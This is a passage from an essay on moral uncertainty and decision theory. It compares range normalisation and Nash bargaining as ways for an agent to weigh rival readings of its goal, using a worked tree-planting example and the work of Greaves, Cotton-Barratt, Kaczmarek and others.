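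The broad approach is hard to apply in practice, since the agent must know roughly where an option stands among all possible options. The three philosophers accept this because they want a standard for what is correct, and they leave open which rules a person should try to follow. They also need a probability distribution that does not change with new evidence, so they use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it held before any evidence. If the agent used its current beliefs about which options it will meet, every new observation would change the units, and the agent could knowingly choose an option it will later regret.

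An agent whose world model has just changed may not have such a prior. Its old model listed decisions about trees, none of which distinguished trunks from root systems, so the three readings have identical scores on that list and therefore identical units. The agent might use those units as the common scale, but that would fix the scale by outcomes on which the readings agree. Otherwise it can write a new distribution over the new options, but then it is choosing the units when it already has the new model.

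### Fixing the scales before or after learning

Wei Dai, an independent researcher who writes on decision theory, raises an objection that bears on whether to fix the units early or late. In the discussion of *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he describes an agent that normalises total utilitarianism before it learns how large the universe is. Suppose the agent gives a 1% chance to a large universe, where total utilitarianism scores its best plan a million points above the alternative, and a 99% chance to a small one, where the gain is one point. The expected gain, about 10,000 points, becomes the unit. If the universe turns out small, the gain is worth only 0.0001 of a unit, and the theory has almost no influence. If the universe turns out large, the theory has a hundred units at stake and outweighs any rival with one unit at stake. The theory therefore receives almost all of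 the agent's effort or almost none, whatever credence the agent gives it.

Armstrong's first reply was to normalise separately for each possible size, so that total utilitarianism would have one unit at stake in either universe. But dividing by a different number for each size does more than rescale the theory. It gives the theory less weight in large universes and more in small ones. A total utilitarian who thought the two universes equally probable and could help only one would choose the large one, whereas the separately normalised function is indifferent between them. Armstrong had no ready improvement.

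One defence of letting the influence swing is that the swing may be the result of a fair bet between theories. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future, at a time when both think that a vast universe and a limited one are equally likely. Tom promises Eve his million dollars if the universe is limited, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it is vast. Each expects to gain by their own standards, because money in a vast universe is worth so much more to Tom. A person who gave credence to both outlooks might have made the same bargain internally, in which case total utilitarianism has almost no influence today because it lost the bet. Dai found this conclusion counterintuitive, and it made him more sceptical of treating theories as delegates who make deals. But he also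 saw that if such deals are forbidden, the person may end up with one option when another is at least as good according to every one of their theories.

The other possibility is to normalise again whenever the agent learns something. In the discussion of *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong calls this "completely time-inconsistent" and says that the agent should normalise once, at a chosen time. Dai replies that the agent will almost certainly regret this, and that the regret suggests something is wrong with the method. Armstrong thinks any method that relies on differences in future expected value will have this problem. His example has one utility function that will settle at 0 or 1 within the next day and can change by at most $10^{-10}$ afterwards, and another that reaches 1 only if a person performs the same action every day for ten years. Normalising now gives the two comparable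 scales, but normalising in two days would multiply the remaining variation in the first by ten billion.

The range of a utility function also depends on what the agent can do. Under total utilitarianism, a person who could take over the universe and fill it with happiness has a range about eight billion times that of a person who controls only an equal per-person share of it. For a utility function with strongly diminishing returns, the ratio might be only 2 or 100. Two people with the same values but different powers would therefore get different compromises, and Dai doubts that an AI should infer different values from people who differ only in capability. Armstrong replies that the method is meant to measure how much is at stake in a person's choices, so someone about to program a powerful AI should have a larger range.

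Both dependences apply to an agent that changes its world model. Suppose the agent keeps the old scale, on which one trunk, one root system and one patch of soil each count as one point, and the new model includes a technique for raising 10,000 shoots from a single grove. This option, Carpet, scores 10,000, 1 and −10. Its weighted sum is 4,999.4 against 6.4 for Mixed, so Trunk alone determines the choice. If instead, under the new model, nothing the agent does can change the number of trunks by more than a hundredth, Trunk has no practical influence despite its weight of 0.5. This is Dai's problem, except that the agent has changed its ontology rather than its estimate of the universe's size. Normalising the ranges after the change restores the balance between the readings, and Carpet beats Seed by only 0.44 to 0.38.

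The agent is worse off than Dai's in one respect. Dai's agent had both universes in its model from the start, so it could have set a scale for each, or fixed a bargain between its theories before learning the facts. An agent that has not yet had its ontological crisis has no separate readings to bargain between and no options on which they differ. It has to normalise afterwards, when the stakes are already visible, and decide whether to normalise again the next time its model changes. If it does, learning a technique for one wood changes how it trades trunks against roots in every other wood. If it does not, one reading may determine all its decisions after the next technique like Carpet.

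## Nash bargaining between readings

A normalised sum needs a unit for each reading before the agent can add anything up. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties share the gains from cooperating, offers a rule that needs no unit, because it multiplies where the other methods add. The mathematician John Nash published the rule in 1950 for two people with equal standing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt it to moral theories by using a person's credences as exponents. For readings of one goal, their version picks the option $o$ that maximises

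$$\prod_i \left(u_i(o)-d_i\right)^{w_i}.$$

The number $d_i$ is the score that reading $i$ is assumed to get if the parties reach no bargain, and together these numbers form the disagreement point. The expression is the Nash product, and it covers only options that give every reading at least $d_i$. Negotiators usually know what will happen if the talks fail, but readings have no such fallback, so the agent's designer has to choose the disagreement point. Here it is each reading's worst score among the four options: 0 for Trunk, 0 for Root and −10 for Soil.

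| Option | Trunk's gain (weight 0.5) | Root's gain (weight 0.4) | Soil's gain (weight 0.1) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Clone | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Mixed | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.4 |

Mixed has the highest Nash product. Leave alone and Clone both score zero because each gives at least one reading no gain, and the product is zero if any gain is zero.

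### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from the formula. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain ought to meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, who defend a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty, give the conditions as follows:

- Rescaling a party's utility function does not change the outcome.
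- No available option dominates the outcome.
- If all parties have the same utility function and the same disagreement score, they all end up with the same utility.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

Readings need the rescaling condition most, and it is easy to check. Replace $u_i$ by $a_i u_i + b_i$, with $a_i$ positive. The disagreement score becomes $a_i d_i + b_i$, so $b_i$ cancels and the gain is simply $a_i$ times what it was. The Nash product becomes

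$$\prod_i \left(a_i (u_i(o)-d_i)\right)^{w_i} = \left(\prod_i a_i^{w_i}\right)\prod_i \left(u_i(o)-d_i\right)^{w_i}.$$

The factor in front is the same for every option, so it doesn't change their order. Recording soil life in a unit a hundred times smaller changed which option had the highest raw weighted sum, but it only multiplies both leading Nash products by $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.58. Mixed still beats Seed, by 11.7 to 9.8.

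For two parties, the proof that only this rule meets the conditions is as follows. Let $x$ and $y$ be the parties' gains, rescaled so that the option with the highest product is at (1, 1). No option or lottery over options can then have $x+y$ greater than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1. Now suppose the parties could choose any point on or below the line $x+y=2$. That set treats both parties alike, so they must gain equally, and (1, 1) is the only undominated point where they do. Cutting the set back to the real options removes only points they did not choose, so the outcome is still (1, 1).

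Nash's parties have equal standing and the readings do not, so each reading's weight becomes the exponent on its gain. Weights of 0.5 for Trunk, 0.4 for Root and 0.1 for Soil correspond to ten equal parties, five with Trunk's preferences, four with Root's and one with Soil's. The unweighted product of the ten parties' gains is Trunk's gain to the fifth power times Root's to the fourth times Soil's, and its tenth root is the weighted product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note a related advantage over following one's favourite theory. Splitting Trunk into two identical copies with a weight of 0.25 each changes nothing, since $x^{a}x^{b}=x^{a+b}$.

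### Why the product favours compromise

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it back into a sum:

$$\sum_i w_i \log\left(u_i(o)-d_i\right).$$

The agent therefore maximises the weighted average of the logarithms of the readings' gains. Equal proportional increases in a gain raise its logarithm by the same amount, so raising a reading's gain from 1 to 2 counts for as much as raising it from 5 to 10. Moving from Seed to Mixed doubles Trunk's gain, which multiplies the product by $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41. Root loses three tenths of its gain and Soil loses a quarter, and with their weights these losses multiply the product by 0.87 and 0.97. Together, the three changes multiply the product by 1.19, which favours Mixed.

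Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as aversion to moral risk. They compare two acts, given two equally likely states of the world and equal credence in two theories. One act gives the theories 2 and 1 in the first state and 1 and 2 in the second. The other gives them 2 and 1 in both states. A weighted sum ranks the acts equally. With a disagreement point of zero, the Nash products are 1.5 and 1.41, so Nash bargaining ranks the first act higher, which gives both theories the same expected score.

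They also give a case in which a compromise is nearly as good, on each theory, as that theory's best option. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. The bargain picks B whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The range-normalised sum picks B over the same interval, so the two rules differ only outside it. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, the sum picks A, while the bargain picks A with probability one third and B with probability two thirds.

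Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as an advantage of the rule that, other things being equal, it divides the gains equally. In their example, an option that gives two parties 4 each beats one that gives them 2 and 6, because 16 is greater than 12. But gains can only be called equal if they are measured in a common unit. If we measure the second party's utility in a unit three times as large, the winning option gives 4 and 1.33, while the losing one gives 2 each. The rule still picks the same option, now the unequal one, as the rescaling condition requires. It favours options that give one reading a large proportional improvement and another a small proportional loss.

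### The exchange rates hidden in the bargain

A weighted sum has explicit exchange rates: so many points of Root are worth one point of Trunk. The bargain has them too, although nobody puts them in. Near a given outcome, the logarithmic form rises by $w_i$ divided by the reading's gain for each extra point on reading $i$. At Mixed these rates are

- Trunk: 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625
- Root: 0.4 / 7 = 0.0571
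- Soil: 0.1 / 6 = 0.0167

Using the rates to add up the gains gives an ordinary weighted sum, and Mixed has the highest total in it too:

| Option | Trunk | Root | Soil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Clone | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Seed | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This is no accident. Write $g_i$ for the gains from any option or lottery and $g_i^*$ for the gains from Mixed. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so

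$$\prod_i \left(\frac{g_i}{g_i^*}\right)^{w_i} \le \sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{g_i^*}.$$

The right-hand side is the total in the table. A lottery's total is the average of its options' totals, so no lottery over these options can have a total above 1, and none has a higher Nash product than Mixed. The agent would have got the same answer by normalising each reading, with units of 8, 7 and 6. Unlike with range or variance normalisation, it learns these units only after it has found the bargain.

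Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that an advantage of bargaining is that two parties can reach a deal without first establishing an exchange rate between their utility functions. The rule needs no such rate as an input, but its result still trades one point of Trunk for 1.09 points of Root, and that rate depends on the menu of options. If Mixed becomes unavailable, while the weights, the other options' scores and the disagreement point stay the same, the best bargain is a lottery that clones with a probability of 0.26 and sows seed with a probability of 0.74. A point of Trunk is then worth 1.78 points of Root, although only the agent's options have changed, not either reading's account of what matters. A defender can reply that the rates are a by-product of a fair procedure and aren't meant to show how the readings truly compare. That seems right, but a defender of range normalisation can say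 the same.

Nash's fourth condition protects the bargain from options that nobody would choose, but only while the disagreement point stays fixed. Fell, the dominated option that made both main normalisation methods switch to Seed, changes nothing if the disagreement point stays at 0, 0 and −10. If the agent recalculates the worst scores with Fell included, Trunk's falls to −90, all of Trunk's gains become large and nearly equal, and the bargain also switches to Seed, by 30.0 to 25.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores among undominated options only. They point out that a normalised sum can be protected in the same way, and they judge the two approaches about equal in this respect.

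Some economists reject the fourth condition because they think a party's claim on the bargain might rise when the best it could hope for rises. Replacing the condition with one of monotonicity, roughly that a party should not lose when its opportunities improve, leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the tree example, each reading could gain at most 10. The largest fraction that all three can reach is two thirds, from a lottery that picks Mixed two times in three and Seed otherwise. (Root gets more, 8 out of 10.) With worst scores as the disagreement point, the method amounts to maximin applied to range-normalised scores. Like the Nash product, it is unaffected by units and zeros, because it measures gains against the best and worst scores. But its usual form has no weights,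 so a strained reading like Soil gets as large a fraction as Trunk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention it as an alternative but do not pursue it.

The two solutions can also agree. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that if two people have enough of some resource, such as money, to compensate each other for any change of plan, the limit of what they can jointly achieve becomes a straight line. Under both solutions, they then maximise the surplus and split it equally. The payments create the common unit that was missing. Trunk and Root have no such resource and can only offer each other concessions on other decisions.

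### Two options and no compromise

Suppose that Clone and Seed are the only options and that the agent has dropped the Soil reading, which leaves Trunk with a weight of 5/9 and Root with 4/9. Let $p$ be the probability of cloning. Trunk gains 6 points if the agent clones and Root gains 8 if it sows, so the Nash product is

$$(6p)^{5/9}\,\left(8(1-p)\right)^{4/9}.$$

The 6 and the 8 factor out as constants, and the remaining product is largest where $\frac{5/9}{p} = \frac{4/9}{1-p}$, which gives $p = 5/9$. The bargain is therefore a lottery in which each reading's preferred option has a probability equal to that reading's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two theories and two opposed options, provided that the disagreement point is each theory's worse option. In this case bargaining gives the same result as the random dictator.

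The sizes of the gains don't affect the bargain. In the earlier choice between careful and careless sowing, where Trunk had 0.01 at stake and Root had 8, the normalised sum always chose the careless version. The bargain chooses it five times in nine, which is better but still treats Root poorly, given that Root has almost everything at stake. The compromise is also only in the odds, because once the coin has landed, one reading gets its full gain and the other gets nothing.

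Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar lottery for a runaway trolley. A person has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push a man named George into its path to save two strangers, and 90% credence in a theory that forbids it. If each theory's chance of being selected equals its credence, and no trade between the theories is possible, she has a one in ten chance of pushing George. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is plausible. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery is most likely to select, which spares George. But when there are two opposed options, she then always follows the theory with more credence, and the problems with following one's favourite theory return. The philosophers leave the choice between the two versions open.

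The lottery does limit fanaticism. Carpet, the technique that raises 10,000 shoots from a single grove, easily won the raw weighted sum. The Nash bargain between all three readings picks Carpet with probability 0.54 and Seed with probability 0.46. A technique that raised a million shoots would have the same probability as Carpet, to the nearest percentage point. Trunk's share of the decision roughly matches its weight, however large its numbers are. But an agent using this rule will still cover the wood with shoots more than half the time.

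Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find another oddity in how the rule favours compromise. A donor called James has a fixed budget and is torn between a theory that favours reducing poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Each theory's score is proportional to the money spent on its cause. Under a weighted sum, James should give everything to one cause, unless the two causes tie. Under the bargain, with worst scores as the disagreement point, he should split the budget in proportion to his credences, which many donors find attractive. But the bargain ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and sending the whole budget to the winner equally highly, since each theory's expected score is the same either way. Few people who want to split a budget would accept the coin as a substitute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as evidence that the bargain recommends splitting for the wrong reason.

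Tossing the coin for each of many woods amounts to a split. An agent that manages a thousand woods and draws lots for each will clone about 556 of them and sow the rest. This does not help an agent with a single wood. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a similar defence of the coin and reply that it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They prefer to settle the theory first.

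### The independence axiom and the binding coin

Allowing lotteries also makes the agent violate expected utility theory. The theory's independence axiom says that if you like option L at least as much as option M, you should still do so after mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions. So if you are indifferent between two options, you must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides between them. Nash bargaining breaks this rule. With only Clone and Seed available, each has a Nash product of 0 because it leaves one reading with no gain, so the agent is indifferent between them. But the agent strictly prefers the weighted coin, which has a Nash product of 3.4, to both. A weighted sum with fixed units can't produce this preference, because a lottery's sum is the average of its options' sums and never exceeds the larger one.

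Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation as an objection in itself. They point out that any rule that truly differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility. An acting agent still faces a practical problem. Suppose the coin lands on Clone. If the agent bargains again before starting work, Clone has a product of 0 and a new toss has a product of 3.4, so it tosses again, and it does the same after every result. It can act only if it treats the first toss as binding. According to the LessWrong post *unpacking geometric rationality*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant says that bargaining lets agents agree on a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions, instead of a single action. Such an agent has to keep to its policy after the draw, even though doing so no longer maximises the product.

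### One decision at a time or all together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection concerns Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the money going to extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours the homeless and is strongly against killing. Taken together, the choices give her four plans:

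| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she has two opposed options each time and tosses a fair coin to decide. Each theory then has an expected score of 0, which is 10 points above its worst. If she bargains over the four plans at once, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. Both theories then score 9, which is 19 points above their worst. Each theory loses on the choice where it has less at stake, a trade that isn't possible when she bargains over the choices separately.

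So the answer depends on how Jenny divides up her decisions. The only non-arbitrary division covers everything she will ever do, and nobody can compute that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories agree that the two issues are separable. Their claim holds when the theories' units are fixed in advance, but not when the sum is normalised on the options at hand, because normalising rescales the gaps of 1 and 19 points to the same size and so produces a tie on each of Jenny's choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues also observe that the normalised version has a small-worlds problem.

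They also propose a way of choosing the right division, which they call decisionism. Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now. She cannot decide on a plan for the rest of her life, but she can easily decide on one of the four plans in the table, so she should bargain over those. This handles Jenny's case well, but it makes the compromise depend on how far ahead the agent can plan. An agent that can plan for only one wood at a time may toss a coin in each, while a better planner with the same three readings and weights would trade a wood that matters to Trunk for one that matters to Root. More computing power would then change how the agent treats trees, even if it had learned nothing new about them.

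One partial remedy uses the implied exchange rates. An agent can bargain once over the widest set of plans it can handle, calculate the rates at the result, and use them as fixed weights in a sum that guides later decisions. In Jenny's case both rates are 0.5/19, and a sum with equal weights gives the right answer on each choice separately. The agent then also satisfies the independence axiom. But it no longer bargains case by case. In effect it has adopted a broad normalisation method that takes its unit from a bargain, and it faces the same difficulty of knowing in advance which plans will be available.

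### What people prefer

Much of the argument for and against the product appeals to intuitions about what is a sensible compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested these intuitions on online participants in the United States. Participants imagined that a health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and had to say which proposal was the best compromise. The proposals would cut waiting time, travel time or the cost of a visit, or add years of life. In one scenario, the first proposal saved the groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per visit, the second saved them 1, 101 and 101, and the third saved each of them 51. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 against 153 for the third, but the third has the largest product by far.

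The researchers generated every scenario of this kind with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101, and found that the sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657. When the outcomes were random numbers from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17%. From the first set, the researchers took 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed and presented each in four contexts to three people, which gave 216 responses for each version of the survey. One version had only text. The others added a bar chart in which the sum's choice had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the product's choice had the largest volume, or both. Each version had 102 participants.

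With charts, between 145 and 165 of the 216 responses matched the product's choice and between 24 and 38 matched the sum's. With text alone, 116 matched the product's and 37 the sum's. Guessing would have given 72 for each. The area chart should have favoured the sum, so the charts probably didn't cause the result. Participants also preferred the product's choice to that of a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty strength where the two differed. The text-only answers are weaker evidence, because when the product and the sum agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it, compared with 85 to 100 with charts.

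This is fairly good evidence that people find the product a better compromise between groups of people, but weaker evidence that it is a better compromise between readings. Patients can be treated unfairly, and a participant who avoids a proposal that leaves one group with a single dollar may be doing so for that reason. It is much less clear that the agent treats the Root reading unfairly by ignoring it. The scenarios also came with a common unit, such as dollars, whereas philosophers considered the product for moral theories because those lack one. Moore and colleagues say that the mathematics carries over to conflicts within one person but that the assumptions may not.

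### The verdicts of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become more favourable to bargaining. In their 2019 draft they tentatively concluded that it was inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum, the one that normalises each theory's scores by their spread, because the product values a gamble as highly as a real compromise and its advice depends on how one divides up decisions. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they called it an open question which of the two approaches was better. According to the published text, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

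The later verdict seems better for an agent with several readings of its goal. The objection about dividing up decisions is strongest when the rival is a sum whose units cover every decision the agent might face, and an agent with a new world model has no settled list of such decisions. The objection about gambles still applies unless the menu contains an option as good as Mixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought in 2019 that the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism, and the Carpet example supports them. They add that this resistance is incomplete. A theory with 1% credence can still get exactly what it wants if the disagreement point is terrible for the 99% theory but, for the 1% theory, hardly worse than the available options.

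## The disagreement point, and whether one reading can still block every action

A Nash bargain must give every reading at least its disagreement score, so a reading can block anything it scores lower than that. If Soil's disagreement score is −10, the lowest score it gives any of the four options, it can block nothing, but if the disagreement score is 0, it can block every action. Whether bargaining prevents paralysis therefore depends on how the agent's designer sets the disagreement scores.

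When people bargain, the facts determine the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If a buyer and a seller cannot agree on the price of a house, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Rival readings of a goal have no such fallback, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call the disagreement point a "free variable" in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach.

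The choice of disagreement point strongly affects what the agent does. In the tree example, disagreement scores of 0, 0 and 0 for Trunk, Root and Soil make the agent leave the land alone. Scores of 0, 0 and −10 lead to Mixed, scores of −90, 0 and −10 lead to Seed, and scores of 0, −1,000 and −1,000 lead to Clone. A designer who can set these scores freely can therefore get any of the four answers, as with the choice of units in a weighted sum.

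Vetoes explain only part of this. Because the Nash product rewards proportional increases, raising a reading's disagreement score also makes each extra point for that reading count for more. When Root's disagreement score rises from 0 to 5, the amount that an extra point of Root at Mixed adds to the logarithm of the product rises from about 0.057 to 0.2. In bargaining between people, a party with little to gain from a deal has the same advantage.

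### The candidates on the tree example

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several natural disagreement points. One is what happens if the agent does nothing. Another is each reading's worst score, either over all the available options or over only the undominated ones. A third is each reading's expected score under the random-dictator lottery.

The table applies each of them to the four original options, then again with one option added. The added option is either Fell, which is dominated and scores −90, 0 and −10, or felling by hand, which scores −90, 0 and 1 and ranks highest under Soil.

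| Disagreement point | Scores with four options | Result with four options | Fell added | Felling by hand added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0, 0, 0 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Worst available scores | 0, 0, −10 | Mixed | Seed | Seed |
| Worst undominated scores | 0, 0, −10 | Mixed | Mixed | Seed |
| Random dictator | 6.6, 5, −5.8 | Mixed | Mixed | Seed (0.95) or Mixed (0.05) |

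### Inaction

On the Soil reading, Leave alone scores 0 and every action scores below 0. Any lottery that includes an action, however improbable, has a negative expected Soil score and is ruled out. Only Leave alone remains, which is the same paralysis that maximin produced. Soil's weight of 0.1 makes no difference, because these lotteries are ruled out before the weights enter the product.

The agent can act if some plan scores at least as well as inaction on every reading. Suppose it can plant by the mixed method and spend part of its budget on restoring soil elsewhere in the wood, and that this plan scores 6, 5 and 1. Even with inaction as the disagreement point, the bargain then picks the new plan. Plans that offset a loss on one reading in this way are easier to find if the agent bargains over many decisions together. But if every other plan scores below inaction on the same reading,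 the agent still can't act.

Doing nothing can also be a sensible compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding quarry with ten giraffes trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. A person can block either shaft, which saves all the animals in it but none in the other, or block neither, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. She has equal credence in two theories. The first values every animal's life at 1, and the second values a giraffe's life at 1 and a canary's at a quarter. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both theories, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second, and blocking neither scores 18 on the first and 9 on the second.

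The random dictator would give the two theories average scores of 15 and 7.5. Both score higher if she blocks neither shaft, which is the Nash bargain. Using either version of the worst scores as the disagreement point gives the same answer. In the tree example, by contrast, the bargain selects Leave alone only if the designer has already made it the disagreement point.

There is still a good argument for choosing inaction. A designer can define it by the agent's outputs, for instance as sending no commands to any machine, and this definition still applies if the agent's world model changes. A designer who worries about irreversible mistakes might even want every reading to have a veto. But inaction is not always neutral, because if the agent has already set felling machines to work, sending no further commands lets them finish.

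### Worst scores

If the disagreement point is each reading's worst score among the available options, no reading can veto an option, because no option scores below that point. The agent still won't choose with certainty an option that some reading ranks last, but it can give that option a high probability in a lottery.

The weakness of this point is that bad options affect it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

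| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, because each of the other three applications scores at least as high on both theories and higher on at least one. If Abdullah splits his credence equally and leaves this application out, the theories' worst scores are 10 and 0, and the bargaining solution is to fund the disease programme. If he includes it, the all-species theory's worst score falls from 10 to −50. Its gains from the other three are then 60, 70 and 65, which are proportionally almost equal, and the solution switches to cash transfers. Fell has the same effect on Trunk.

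Taking the worst scores only from undominated options excludes the migraine research and Fell, but not felling by hand. Felling by hand lowers Trunk's disagreement score to −90 and moves the agent from Mixed to Seed, although neither bargain includes it.

Another objection is that the disagreement point may be impossible to reach. No option or lottery in the original tree example gives Trunk 0, Root 0 and Soil −10 together. Trunk scores 0 only if the agent leaves the land alone, and then Soil scores 0 too. This makes it hard to describe the point as what happens without a bargain, and leaves little to say in its favour beyond the results it gives.

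### The random dictator

The agent can always run the random-dictator lottery that sets this disagreement point, so at least one outcome always meets every reading's minimum. In the tree example, Clone fails because it gives Root only 2, and Seed and Leave alone fail because they give Trunk 4 and 0. Mixed is the only one of the four actions that meets every minimum without a lottery. Its gains over the disagreement point are 1.4, 2 and 1.8, and no lottery has a higher Nash product.

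This choice also gives each reading a guarantee in proportion to its weight. With probability $w_i$ the lottery picks reading $i$'s best option, and otherwise it picks something no worse than reading $i$'s worst. A reading with weight 0.4 therefore gets, on average, at least 40% of the distance from its worst score to its best. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the same starting point for choices between discrete options, and they let the theories make contracts before the draw about what each will do if it wins.

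When the disagreement point is a random dictator and there are only two options, readings that disagree about them have nothing to bargain over. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* uses this disagreement point in the case of a person who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Under the bargain she eats meat with a probability of 90%, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably require her to refrain. Greaves wanted a rule that responds to how much each theory has at stake, and she finds that this one does so only if there are many options.

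Fell leaves this disagreement point unchanged, but felling by hand lowers Trunk's score from 6.6 to −2.4. The agent then sows seed with probability 0.95 and otherwise uses the mixed method. So an option that the bargain never selects can change the result if it scores highest on one reading.

Greaves raises another difficulty for the Nash product, which arises under any of these disagreement points. If a person has some credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally, the approach is "near-silent", because that theory gains nothing from any agreement and so every option has a product of zero. She thinks this suggests a relevant difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. An agent could drop a reading that scores all its options alike, as it can when it normalises. But a reading with tiny differences between its scores would still have its full influence, because rescaling a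 reading's scores doesn't change which option the rule selects.

### A veto for a reading with a weight of 0.001

The random dictator ends complete paralysis in the tree example, but each reading can still veto some compromises. Suppose the agent also considers a far-fetched fourth reading, Purity, on which "more trees" means a wood with a single kind of growth. Purity has a weight of 0.001, and the other three weights shrink slightly to make room. It scores Leave alone 0, Clone and Seed −1 each, and Mixed −100.

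The random dictator now clones or sows with total probability 0.8991, so Purity's disagreement score is −0.8991. A lottery that gives Mixed a probability of $m$ lowers Purity's score by $100m$. Purity's disagreement score alone therefore limits Mixed to a probability of less than 1% in any lottery that the readings can agree on.

Trunk's and Root's minimums rule out giving Mixed even a tenth of a percentage point. The proof uses a combined score, equal to four times a lottery's Trunk score plus three times its Root score. Clone and Seed each score 46, Mixed scores 53 and Leave alone scores 0. The random dictator averages 46 × 0.8991, or about 41.4, and any lottery that meets both minimums must score at least that much. Giving Mixed a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.05, but to stay within Purity's limit the agent must take ten percentage points from Clone and Seed, which loses 4.6.

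The only possible agreement is therefore the random-dictator lottery, in which the agent clones with probability of about 0.5, sows with probability 0.4 and does nothing with probability 0.1. Mixed would be better for the three readings that hold 99.9% of the weight, but Purity, which holds the remaining 0.1%, prevents it. The size of Purity's objection matters little. Its veto would still be complete if all its scores were divided by a million, or if it scored Mixed −1.2 instead of −100.

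Purity has little effect under other rules. Mixed still has a higher range-normalised sum than Seed, 0.739 against 0.680. Nash bargaining with the worst scores as the disagreement point gives Mixed a probability of 0.98 and Seed 0.02. Purity has some influence here, more than its weight might suggest, but no veto.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism because every bargainer must accept the outcome. In their example, a person who is almost certain that she should pay to protect children from malaria has a tiny credence in a religion on which saving souls matters astronomically more. This requirement stops the religion from taking over, however much value it places on saving souls. But the same requirement lets Purity block a compromise. A designer might discard all readings below some minimum weight, which brings back the problem of how to count readings. If the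 agent divided a reading with substantial weight into many near-copies, each copy could fall below the minimum and the whole reading could be lost.

### When a low-weight reading wins outright

Even without a veto, the option preferred by a low-weight reading can also be chosen if the other readings have low enough disagreement scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens for two theories and two options. Let reading 1 have the large weight $w_1$ and prefer option A, and let reading 2 have the small weight $w_2$ and prefer option B. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the readings' stakes, the difference between each reading's scores for the two options. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the amount by which each reading's score for B exceeds its disagreement score.

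Start with B for certain and move a small probability $\varepsilon$ to A. Reading 1's gain rises to $g_1 + \varepsilon s_1$, and reading 2's gain falls to $g_2 - \varepsilon s_2$. The logarithm of the Nash product changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{w_1 s_1}{g_1} - \frac{w_2 s_2}{g_2}\right).$$

If the expression in brackets is negative, the move makes the product smaller. A larger move is worse still, because the logarithm flattens as its argument grows. B therefore wins outright if

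$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} > \frac{s_1}{g_1}\cdot\frac{g_2}{s_2}.$$

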